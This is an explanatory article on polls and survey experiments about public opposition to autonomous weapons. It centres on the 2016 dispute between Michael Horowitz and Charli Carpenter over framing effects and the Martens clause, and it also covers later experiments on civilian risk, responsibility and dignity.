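# Michael Horowitz's survey experiments on public opposition to autonomous weapons

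## Autonomous weapons, the public conscience and what ordinary polls show

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. A coalition of campaigners has pressed for an international ban since 2013. They argue, among other things, that most people find it morally wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, and that the laws of war give this reaction some weight. Polls tend to find more people against such weapons than for them. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that this opposition weakened when he described the weapons as protecting US troops or as more effective than the alternatives. He had built on a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016).

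Horowitz directs Perry World House, a center for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. His official biography, the Department of War's *Michael C. Horowitz*, lists him as a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, a post he held from July 2023 until 2024.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

International forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the United States uses its own, set out in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Horowitz presented the directive's January 2023 revision to reporters and stressed that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

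*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how an autonomous weapon works. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. It fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

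A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) and the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that only advises a human commander. According to the ICRC, militaries now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always with an operator watching who can step in.

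Someone answering a poll probably has very little of this in mind. Campaigners usually speak of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning systems beyond meaningful human control, and as late as 2018 they wrote that no such weapons existed yet. A respondent who hears the phrase probably pictures a future machine hunting people rather than a ship's gun shooting down a missile, and could reasonably oppose the first while accepting the second.

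### The Martens clause

Public opinion enters the legal argument through the Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience where no treaty rule applies. The clause dates from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, where the great powers wanted a treaty spelling out the rights and duties of occupying armies, and smaller states feared that it would leave their civilians exposed. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the stalemate with the clause, a general assurance that custom, humanity and public conscience would still protect people whom the written rules did not cover. States have since put versions of it into the Geneva Conventions and most treaties that prohibit weapons, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

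Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, since customary law still applies. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave it a larger role, as a guide to interpreting unclear rules. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be unlawful only because it offends them. The argument that the clause supports banning autonomous weapons relies on this last reading, as a post on the ICRC's blog (2017) pointed out. The United States rejects that reading. Its delegation argued at a 2015 meeting that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, but granted that humanity and conscience are relevant to the moral debate.

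The fullest statement of the campaigners' case is *Heed the Call* (2018), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. They argue that the legal dispute matters less than it seems, because on any reading states ought to weigh humanity and conscience when a new weapon appears. Their precedent is the blinding laser, which states banned in 1995 after a campaign that drew on the language of the clause. They judge what the public conscience dictates from the opinions of governments and the public, using polls as part of their evidence of public opinion. But they concede that polls "by themselves, are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", partly because the wording of a question can sway the answers and an answer need not reflect any moral thought. They put more trust in experts who have considered the matter at length.

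Opponents of a ban take this criticism further. Writing for the political science site Good Authority after the 2014 talks in Geneva, Carpenter summarized their view that public opinion is fickle, divided and easy to manipulate, and may rest on self-interest or on fears created by hype. She argued that this can be checked. If the public conscience is supposed to count, researchers should measure it and ask people for their reasons, to see whether principles of humanity play any part in their answers.

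### Carpenter's 2013 survey

Between May 10 and 12, 2013, the polling firm YouGov put Carpenter's questions about autonomous weapons to 1,000 Americans online, matching them to the population on traits such as age, race, income, party and military status. The margin of error was 3.6 points.

Respondents first read that people steer today's drones from a distance, while several countries are working on robotic weapons that can choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. Carpenter (2013) reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* that 55% of respondents were opposed (39% strongly, 16% somewhat), 26% were in favor (10% strongly) and 18% were not sure. When asked about the campaign for a treaty requiring "human involvement in all decisions to take human life", 53% supported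 it, 19% opposed it and 28% were not sure.

The first of these is a baseline question, without any added scenario or argument. Respondents had to assume for themselves who would use the weapons, against whom, and what the alternative would be. The free-text answers Carpenter also collected give some idea of what they assumed.

Supporters mostly wrote about protecting American troops. In her first report on the survey, for the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter called this the most common reason, at about half of the answers she had coded so far. Hardly any supporters argued that machines might commit fewer war crimes than frightened or angry soldiers, although some specialists defend the weapons for that reason. Opponents gave a wider range of reasons. Some were practical, such as malfunctions, hacking or use by a future tyrant, and a very few people feared a robot uprising. Most reasons were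 moral. Three of the four labels that Carpenter most often attached to opponents' comments were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians", and one respondent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Others simply called the idea creepy or sick. Carpenter also reported that most people who ticked "not sure" would prefer caution, though she gave sample comments rather than an exact figure.

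Carpenter took these answers as evidence that opposition rests on principle and not on hype. They offer some support for that view, since a respondent who mentions conscience unprompted has at least thought of it. But the reasons people write down after choosing an answer are not always the reasons they chose it, and people can set aside a sincere moral objection when something else they value is at stake. Carpenter also presented the results in Geneva as a consultant to Article 36, a disarmament group associated with the campaign, though she said she was taking no side on the value of the Martens clause.

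Campaigners have most often repeated the finding about soldiers, who might be expected to want autonomous weapons if the weapons protect them. The university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), put opposition among active-duty personnel at 73%, with 65% strongly opposed, the highest of any group. Opposition was 63% among veterans and 62% among military families. The active-duty figure is by far the least reliable of the three. Fewer than one American adult in a hundred is on active duty, so unless YouGov recruited extra service members, a matched sample of 1,000 would contain perhaps ten or fewer. The figures for veterans and military families come from larger groups and also show majority opposition, though by a smaller margin.

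### Later polls

At the end of 2018, the research company Ipsos polled 18,795 adults in 26 countries about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch commissioned the poll on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking a ban. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing these weapons and that they would pick and attack targets without human intervention when it asked about their use in war. Overall, 61% opposed their use, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Ipsos published the results in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019).

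Views varied widely by country. Opposition reached 78% in Turkey and 74% in South Korea, while the two sides tied at 41% in Israel and 50% were in favor in India. In the United States, 52% were opposed and 24% in favor. When Ipsos gave opponents a list of possible concerns, 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% thought that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% worried about technical failures. This fits Carpenter's free-text answers, though respondents can tick a ready-made moral statement more easily than they can write one.

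An Ipsos poll in January 2017 had found 56% opposed, so Human Rights Watch concluded that public sentiment was "hardening". The comparison is weak because the earlier poll covered 23 countries and used slightly different wording. The changes within countries were also erratic, with opposition rising by 24 points in China in under two years and falling by 10 in Russia. Both polls surveyed members of online panels, who in poorer countries can differ a lot from the general population.

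In a more recent poll, on February 25, 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were then in a public dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's technology. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% of respondents said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans.

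The 79% isn't comparable with the 55% of 2013 and the 52% of 2018, so it doesn't show that American opposition has soared. The earlier questions were about a kind of weapon, while the 79% agreed with a principle, which is easy to do when the question presents no tradeoff. Other answers in the same survey were less lopsided. When asked what the country should do about AI-controlled weapons, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, 49% wanted to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. Yet 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it.

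Another Morning Consult poll, from early March 2026, shows how much answers to similar questions can differ within a single sample. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% of 2,200 adults agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". Asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to take a life without a human making the final decision, 57% said no and 29% said yes. In September 2025, Gallup found 48% of Americans against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% in favor. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that opinion changed when people considered that another country might be building them.

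### How a survey experiment works

When two polls disagree, the cause may be the wording, the sample, the date or a real change of mind, and usually nobody can tell which. A survey experiment isolates the effect of the wording. The researcher takes one sample, gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, and compares the answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in age, politics, attitudes to war and everything else, measured or not. If their answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the wording caused the difference.

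An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 250 people read one version of a question about autonomous weapons and 50% of them oppose the weapons, while another 250 read a second version and 40% do. The difference is 10 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference would bounce around from sample to sample, is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 250 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 250) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

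A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. Zero lies outside the interval, so the second wording very probably lowers opposition, but the data fit a trivial effect about as well as a huge one. With four times as many respondents, the interval would be half as wide, running from roughly 6 to 14 points.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but whether they resemble the country depends on how the researcher found the respondents. The experiment measures the gap in opposition between the groups, not whether the "real" level of opposition is 50% or 40%.

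Critics had accused Human Rights Watch of using the phrase "killer robots" as a scare tactic, so Carpenter randomly varied the wording in her 2013 survey. In the first question, 500 people read about "robotic weapons" and the other 500 about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by name. She reported on Duck of Minerva that the labels made almost no difference, and that any difference fell within the margin of error. With groups of 500, that margin is about 6 points either way, so her result is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one. Both halves had also just read the same description of machines firing with no human in the loop, so a frightening name may not have added much. Three years later, Horowitz instead varied what respondents were told the weapons could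 do.

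## The 2016 experiment and the dispute over what it measured

Horowitz published his experiment in Research & Politics as *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). He accepted Carpenter's finding that Americans tended to oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wanted to know whether that opposition would persist once political leaders began arguing for the weapons. Carpenter criticized the article on the blog Duck of Minerva in March 2016. Horowitz defended it there the following week in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

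### What respondents read

Horowitz ran two related surveys in 2015 with an online convenience sample, which was easy to recruit but did not represent the population. Millar and Moon (2016) reproduce the wording in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The baseline group read a description of autonomous weapons that closely followed Carpenter's, then said whether they would approve or disapprove of the United States developing them.

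Horowitz's question differs from Carpenter's. She had asked how people felt about a trend toward *using* the weapons in war, whereas he asked about *developing* them and named the United States as the developer. Someone could want the country to develop a weapon, perhaps to understand it or deter others, and still hope that nobody uses it.

Other groups read the same passage and then had to suppose that the weapons would be used either to protect or to attack, and that they either were or were not more effective than the other options. In the most favorable of the four combinations, the weapons would guard US military personnel on ships and bases against "foreign militaries and militant groups", and would do it better than anything else available.

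Comparing the two "protect" groups isolates the effect of the claim about effectiveness. Comparing a "protect" group with the "attack" group that read the same claim isolates the effect of the purpose. Comparisons with the baseline group are harder to interpret because that group read about neither effectiveness nor purpose.

### What Horowitz found

Carpenter gives the baseline result as 48% opposed, 38% in support and 15% unsure, which adds up to 101 because of rounding. Both Carpenter and Horowitz treated this as agreeing with her 2013 survey, and Horowitz argued that the match should increase confidence in his convenience sample, which it should, slightly. Opponents outnumber supporters in both surveys, but by 29 points in hers and only 10 in his. The sample, the year and the question all differ, so nobody can say what caused the gap. A similar baseline also doesn't guarantee that the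 frames would shift opinion in a national sample by the same amount.

Support for developing the weapons rose by a statistically significant amount, though not necessarily a large one, when Horowitz presented them in a positive light. Others describe the size of the change differently depending on their view of the study. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who later ran their own experiment, wrote in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that opposition "weakens substantially" when the weapons have greater military utility. Carpenter wrote that respondents became "somewhat less averse".

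Carpenter also wrote that 50% of respondents remained *strongly* opposed after reading the favorable frames, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline in which only 48% were opposed at all. She does not say which group or which answers the 50% covers, so it can't be compared with the baseline to estimate the frames' effect.

Horowitz concluded that public opposition to autonomous weapons is "contextual". He also concluded that it was "too early to argue" that the weapons violate the Martens clause on the grounds that the public opposes them. Campaigners were making that argument. At a UN meeting in April 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) had said that there was "already considerable evidence" that fully autonomous weapons run counter to the public conscience.

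### The nuclear weapons study behind the design

Horowitz modeled his experiment on research into whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as taboo. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald and others had argued that no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because people have come to see using them first as unthinkable. According to the magazine Washington Monthly (2011), a real taboo should not weaken easily when the apparent benefits and drawbacks of breaking it change. Researchers can therefore test the idea by describing a nuclear strike as more useful and seeing whether support for it rises.

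Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, ran this test and found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Willingness to use them rose sharply when they offered an advantage over conventional weapons against an important target. In one scenario, quoted in a reader's comment under Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva, a nuclear strike on a laboratory in Syria was twice as likely as a conventional strike to destroy it, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it.

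Horowitz applied the same logic to autonomous weapons and concluded that opposition to them was contextual, "as with nuclear weapons". The parallel is reasonable, but his design is looser. In the Syrian scenario, respondents chose between two weapons for the same job, so anyone who picked the nuclear strike had accepted that weapon in return for a stated advantage. Horowitz's respondents had no second weapon to choose and only approved or disapproved of a development program, so their approval may have reflected a wish to keep American sailors safe rather than acceptance of autonomous weapons.

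### Whether the frames lead respondents to an answer

Carpenter first objected that Horowitz had asked leading questions, and that such questions will get almost any answer a researcher wants. Polling firms such as YouGov advise their clients not to prime respondents. If she had asked people to imagine autonomous weapons turning on their masters or slaughtering civilians, she wrote, Horowitz "would have been the first to cry foul". She thought context should come from respondents, when they explain their answers in their own words.

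Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had compared framed answers with unframed ones to see whether context matters, a standard method in public opinion research. He added that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled view of them, so an unframed question captures a first reaction. In a real political debate, they would hear arguments, mostly from governments and campaigners who know far more than they do. Open-ended questions also have problems, because people find moral reactions hard to put into words and may answer differently the next time.

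Horowitz is right about the method. A leading question spoils a poll because readers take the result as the level of public support, but his experiment measured how the wording changed people's answers. Carpenter largely conceded this in a comment under his reply, where she said that she didn't object to survey experiments in general, only to what he inferred from this one.

A stronger version of her objection is that the frames may have led respondents to answer a different question. Peter Asaro had raised it a year earlier. He is a philosopher and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign for a ban. Horowitz presented survey results at the April 2015 UN meeting, and Wareham (2015) reports in *Report on Activities* that the committee asked him there about the survey's method. Asaro (2015) suggested in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching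 Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* that Horowitz had confused people's wish to protect their troops with their opinion of autonomous weapons.

Millar and Moon illustrate the problem with an invented question about whether your government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. A respondent can answer based on the mention of terrorism alone, without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Millar and Moon argue that people can respond to a phrase like "protect US military personnel" in the same way. The two belong to the Open Roboethics initiative, which ran a competing poll, but this doesn't affect the merits of their argument.

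Research on nuclear weapons gives it some support. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected US troop deaths rose. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, an earlier study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans surveyed about a hypothetical war with Iran put protecting US troops and achieving American war aims ahead of avoiding nuclear use and civilian deaths. If saving American soldiers raises support for nuclear strikes, a rise in support for autonomous weapons under a similar frame is weak evidence about attitudes toward autonomy.

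This also weakens one of Horowitz's own points. He had correctly objected that a plain question like Carpenter's can't separate dislike of autonomous weapons from dislike of weapons in general, since a pacifist will oppose both. Adding a scenario doesn't separate them either, unless some respondents judge a human-controlled weapon in the same scenario. Horowitz listed comparisons with other weapons among the next steps for research.

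### Whether the frames favor the weapons

Carpenter's second objection was that Horowitz had tested only arguments for the weapons. Her 2013 respondents had volunteered many reasons against them, including civilian deaths, machines going haywire and a greater likelihood of war. She thought testing these could have made a large difference. As evidence, she cited an experiment by Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein, then a working paper, in which people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on how many civilians would die.

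Horowitz answered that he had told some respondents that the weapons were *not* more effective than the alternatives. He admitted that he had told no group the weapons were worse, and explained that Carpenter had already shown that the public opposed them. He thought the interesting question was whether anything could reduce that opposition. If respondents had stayed opposed even when told the weapons were effective and would protect US troops, that would have been "especially strong evidence" of how deep the opposition was. He strongly suspected that describing the weapons as worse would increase opposition, and thought this worth testing.

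This is a good defense of the experiment as a test of whether opposition is too firm to shift, since that test only requires trying to move opinion in one direction. It is a poor defense if the aim is to describe how opinion responds to context in general, because Horowitz gave respondents several reasons to become more favorable and none to become less so. Describing the weapons as "not more effective" removes an advantage without adding a drawback. But Carpenter overstated her case when she called the conditions purely favorable. Respondents who read that the weapons would be used to attack and were no more effective than other options had little reason to approve.

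Millar and Moon agreed with Carpenter that the choice of conditions was biased, but they defended the claim about effectiveness. Plenty of weapons can protect a base, so that part of the frame is not specific to autonomous weapons. Being more effective than every alternative would set autonomous weapons apart, and it is morally relevant for anyone who judges actions by their results.

The lack of opposing arguments also makes it hard to apply the size of the effect to politics. Horowitz wanted his frames to represent what leaders might say, but in a public debate opponents would respond. Sagan and Valentino studied this for nuclear weapons in 2025 by pairing arguments for and against their use. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, the Stanford center that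 Sagan co-directs. The main exception was the warning that an American strike would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Opinion on autonomous weapons may behave differently, particularly since people have thought about them less. Still, the effect of Horowitz's one-sided frames is probably closer to the most an argument can achieve than to what it would achieve in a real debate.

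### Whether the study measures expediency

Carpenter's third objection was the most serious for the legal argument. She held that the public conscience means what people think is right, not what they would accept because it is useful, so in her view Horowitz had measured when people will set aside their moral views for practical reasons. In her later comment, she wrote that he had asked respondents "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

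Carpenter drew a comparison with surveys about torture. More Americans say they support torture if the question describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works. Yet the political scientists Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators found that a majority opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when the scenario was favorable to torture. Carpenter thought it would be wrong to conclude from the change in some people's answers that Americans had no moral objection to torture. Conscience can limit what people will do to pursue their interests without making them indifferent to those interests.

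Horowitz, who noted that he was not a lawyer, answered that nothing in the Martens clause restricts the public conscience to particular kinds of belief. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate moral beliefs from practical ones. For example, one person may want to spare civilians because killing them is wrong, and another because civilian deaths undermine a war's legitimacy. Weighing good and bad consequences can also be moral reasoning, unless the clause rests on the Kantian view that consequences do not determine what is right.

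Horowitz's argument is stronger on this last point. A parent who approves of a weapon because it would bring more soldiers home alive is not obviously setting morality aside. In *Greater Goods* (2020), Rathbun and Stein, whose earlier work Carpenter had cited, argue that scholars of international relations wrongly equate judging by consequences with national selfishness. Carpenter accepted that someone who backs autonomous weapons to protect civilians is making a moral argument, so she can't object to judging by consequences as such. Her objection has to be that the frames mentioned only American lives and American military success.

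That narrower objection is fair, because Horowitz's respondents read nothing about anyone on the other side and he did not ask them for their reasons. Some may have changed their answer because they judged that saving lives outweighed their objection, others because they set it aside, and others because they never had one. The data look the same in all three cases. Asaro had made this point at the UN, arguing that a researcher who uses opinion as a sign of conscience has to connect it to people's moral values. Carpenter at least tried to do so by collecting reasons.

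The torture comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because a majority still opposed torture after hearing the case for it, while just short of a majority of Horowitz's sample opposed autonomous weapons before hearing any arguments.

### From the finding to the Martens clause

Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rises when people hear that the weapons are useful. Carpenter accepted this finding and called it unsurprising. Horowitz also concluded that it is too early to say, based on public opposition, that the weapons violate the public conscience. That legal conclusion requires at least three assumptions beyond the finding.

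Horowitz's argument assumes that an attitude must hold steady under different framings to count as a dictate of conscience, but he never says how steady. In his reply, he lists other subjects on which researchers have found that context shapes attitudes, including race, poverty, same-sex marriage and torture. If any shift disqualified an opinion, it would also be too early to say that torture offends the public conscience, and hardly anyone would accept that. He needs a threshold for how much an attitude can shift, and a reason to apply it to autonomous weapons in particular.

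He also has to assume that people who changed their answer had changed their moral view, or had not held a firm one. But the frames asked respondents to suppose that certain things were true. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they expect malfunctions might well approve, without any change in their values, when told to assume that the weapons work better than any alternative. Their original opposition would depend on a factual belief, and whether it ought to change would depend on whether the weapons really are that good.

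Finally, the clause refers to the conscience of the public at large, which is hard to infer from a convenience sample of Americans. Carpenter faced the same difficulty, and she acknowledged that the question needs data from around the world.

Horowitz can reply that he was not trying to prove that the public conscience permits the weapons. He took no position on a ban and wrote only that "the bar for speaking for humanity" should be high. Read this way, his result does count against campaigners who infer the public conscience directly from a poll. If some opponents would approve of the weapons on hearing that they guard bases well, the number of opponents overstates how many reject them unconditionally. Carpenter denied that the experiment had "any bearing" on her original result. That went too far, because she too had used survey answers as evidence of conscience. But campaigners also appeal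 to the views of governments and experts, which the experiment didn't measure. Even a firm public consensus might not settle the law. According to Wareham, the Greek delegation told the 2015 meeting that it had "doubts" about whether a principle as general as the Martens clause was enough to produce binding new rules.

Sensitivity to a weapon's benefits also does not rule out a moral aversion to the weapon itself. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge military strikes that varied in civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that the type of weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. A comparable test for autonomous weapons would describe two strikes with the same target, risk to civilians and chance of success, but a person would choose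 the target in one and a machine would choose it in the other.

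## Later experiments on which arguments change support

Neither side of the 2016 dispute knew how many opponents reject autonomous weapons in principle and how many reject them because of what they expect the weapons to do. Horowitz had not collected respondents' reasons, and Carpenter had not tested whether the reasons she collected would hold up against counterarguments. Horowitz took up the problem again with Sarah Maxey, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago, in a working paper called *Morally Opposed?* (2020). Horowitz and Maxey (2026) kept the title but revised the theory when they published the paper in the journal Conflict Management and Peace Science.

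### Four kinds of reasoning

Horowitz and Maxey sort attitudes by whether a person holds them with moral conviction (as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or usefulness) and by whether they concern the weapon's inherent nature or the outcomes of using it. This gives four kinds of reasoning, and the stability of a person's view should depend on which kind supports it.

The 2020 version crossed morality with effectiveness to define four types: moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology skeptics. These names fit the later scheme well enough. People who reason from moral instinct think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however well it does so. Those concerned with moral outcomes may feel just as strongly, but about the civilians the weapon would kill or spare. Those concerned with operational outcomes care whether the weapon works, while technology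 skeptics distrust such machines without seeing this as a moral matter. Evidence that the weapons perform well should sway people who care about outcomes but have little effect on those who object by moral instinct.

The data came from two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey of Americans and a better source than the 2016 convenience sample. Moral conviction was common. Opponents objected to the weapons for different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

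In 2016, Horowitz treated movement in people's answers as a reason to doubt that public conscience condemned the weapons. On the newer theory, an attitude can change and still be a moral one, as when someone convinced that killing civilians is wrong accepts a weapon on learning that it would kill fewer of them. Carpenter was therefore right that moral concern is widespread, even though part of the opposition is conditional, as Horowitz argued. But his 2016 frames left out civilians, whose protection seems to be the outcome that matters most.

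### Risk of error

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested how much the risk to civilians matters in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published in Security Studies in 2024. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for gender and party. The sample still differed somewhat from the population in education and party identification, so the differences between experimental groups are more reliable than the overall levels of support.

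All respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could strike it with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot picks the target, or with an autonomous one, whose computer program picks the target "without further human input". Either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might hit civilians mistaken for insurgents. Respondents then chose which drone the commander should use.

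This setup fixes the main weakness of the 2016 design. Both drones protect the troops equally well, so wanting to keep soldiers safe is no reason to pick the autonomous one. A general dislike of weapons also cannot explain a preference for one drone over the other.

The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk of hitting civilians and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share of people who chose it divided by the share who didn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. In the control group, which read nothing about the relative risk, 7% chose the autonomous drone, so the odds were 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. The next group's odds ratio was 2.01, so its odds were about twice as high, at 0.15, and its share was about 0.15/1.15, or 13%. The same calculation gives the rest of the last column, which is approximate.

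| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison of the two drones | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.24 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

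When an autonomous weapon was modestly better than a human pilot at sparing civilians, the share of respondents who preferred it rose from a small minority to a majority. A larger advantage added little support, and about a third of respondents still preferred the pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians by mistake. These respondents are the most likely to have been acting on what Horowitz and Maxey called moral instinct, although some may not have believed the figures.

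The equal-risk group comes close to a direct test of whether people mind a machine choosing the target. Nearly nine in ten chose the human-piloted drone even though the danger to civilians was the same. Respondents had to pick one drone, however, so the result includes mild preferences as well as strong objections and doesn't show how many people oppose autonomous weapons. Respondents also had to guess which drone was more likely to destroy the camp. In a separate survey, people who expected the autonomous drone to be better at accomplishing the mission were more likely to choose it.

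Merely stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds, probably because people had assumed otherwise. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of misidentifying a target, their estimates averaged around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Respondents who thought the two risks were roughly equal still leaned toward the human pilot, so expected errors explain only part of the aversion.

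Carpenter had complained on Duck of Minerva that the 2016 frames favored the weapons, and this experiment partly addresses that complaint. All participants read that civilians might die. But no group read that the autonomous drone was the more dangerous of the two, so the experiment shows how much favorable information raises support but not how much unfavorable information lowers it. Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone, so support could hardly have fallen much further.

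By 2018, Horowitz had apparently tested support for autonomous weapons when respondents read that they would be less effective than human forces. In a lecture at Colgate University that March, he reported that a cost-benefit framing still drew more support than a moral one, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News. The result is surprising, and a student newspaper's summary of a talk is weak evidence for it.

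### Responsibility and human dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, because the commander could not foresee them and the machine cannot be a moral agent. To test whether this worries the public, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave a fifth group the equal-risk version and added that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. Support for the autonomous drone was almost the same in this group as in the group that read only about equal risk.

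A further survey of 1,037 Americans suggests that this is not because people already assume someone will be held accountable. Of those surveyed, 57% thought legal accountability for civilian deaths would be harder to establish with the autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. Yet these beliefs did not predict which drone people chose, and respondents in the main experiment seldom mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. People seem to recognize the problem when a researcher raises it, but they don't seem to give it much weight. The added sentence was also a weak remedy, because it told respondents that officers would answer for the strike but not how anyone would establish fault when a program had picked the target.

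Another common objection is that being killed by an algorithm violates human dignity, because the machine treats a person as a data point and cannot understand what it means to kill. Better technology would not answer this objection, so the researchers did not vary it in the scenario. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the same respondents whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an autonomous execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

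People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is a correlation, and some correlation was almost inevitable because the question about only humans killing humans is so similar to the choice between the drones. The pattern also depended on the risk to civilians. Many people with concerns about dignity seem to have chosen the autonomous drone anyway when it was even modestly safer for civilians.

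In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference between the drones in respect for human dignity, but 41% thought it less ethical for the program to do the killing. Written comments from the main experiment help explain the gap. Some respondents wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that computers lack compassion, but the researchers found no clear appeals to dignity, a word used mostly by philosophers and lawyers. A weak result for dignity therefore doesn't count as strongly against a moral objection that people would put more plainly.

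*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that public support for restrictions may not last if autonomous weapons become better than people at telling civilians from fighters. It advises campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the argument that automated killing is immoral, since technical progress could invalidate the first. The prediction assumes that people would believe the weapons had improved. In the experiment the researchers stated the risks as facts, whereas in a real dispute critics would contest an army's claims about them.

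### The same arguments in other countries

People may approve more readily of attacking an insurgent camp than other targets, and Americans' views may not be typical. To address both problems, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, including Anja Dahlmann, ran a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. As before, they varied the information about targeting risk, and they also varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

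Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the Boko Haram scenario had produced the earlier findings, though a small effect could have gone undetected. For the argument about public conscience, the similar response to risk is more informative than the different levels of support, because it shows that people outside the United States also worry about hitting the wrong people and are also willing to accept an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes.

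### Autonomous weapons among other military uses of AI

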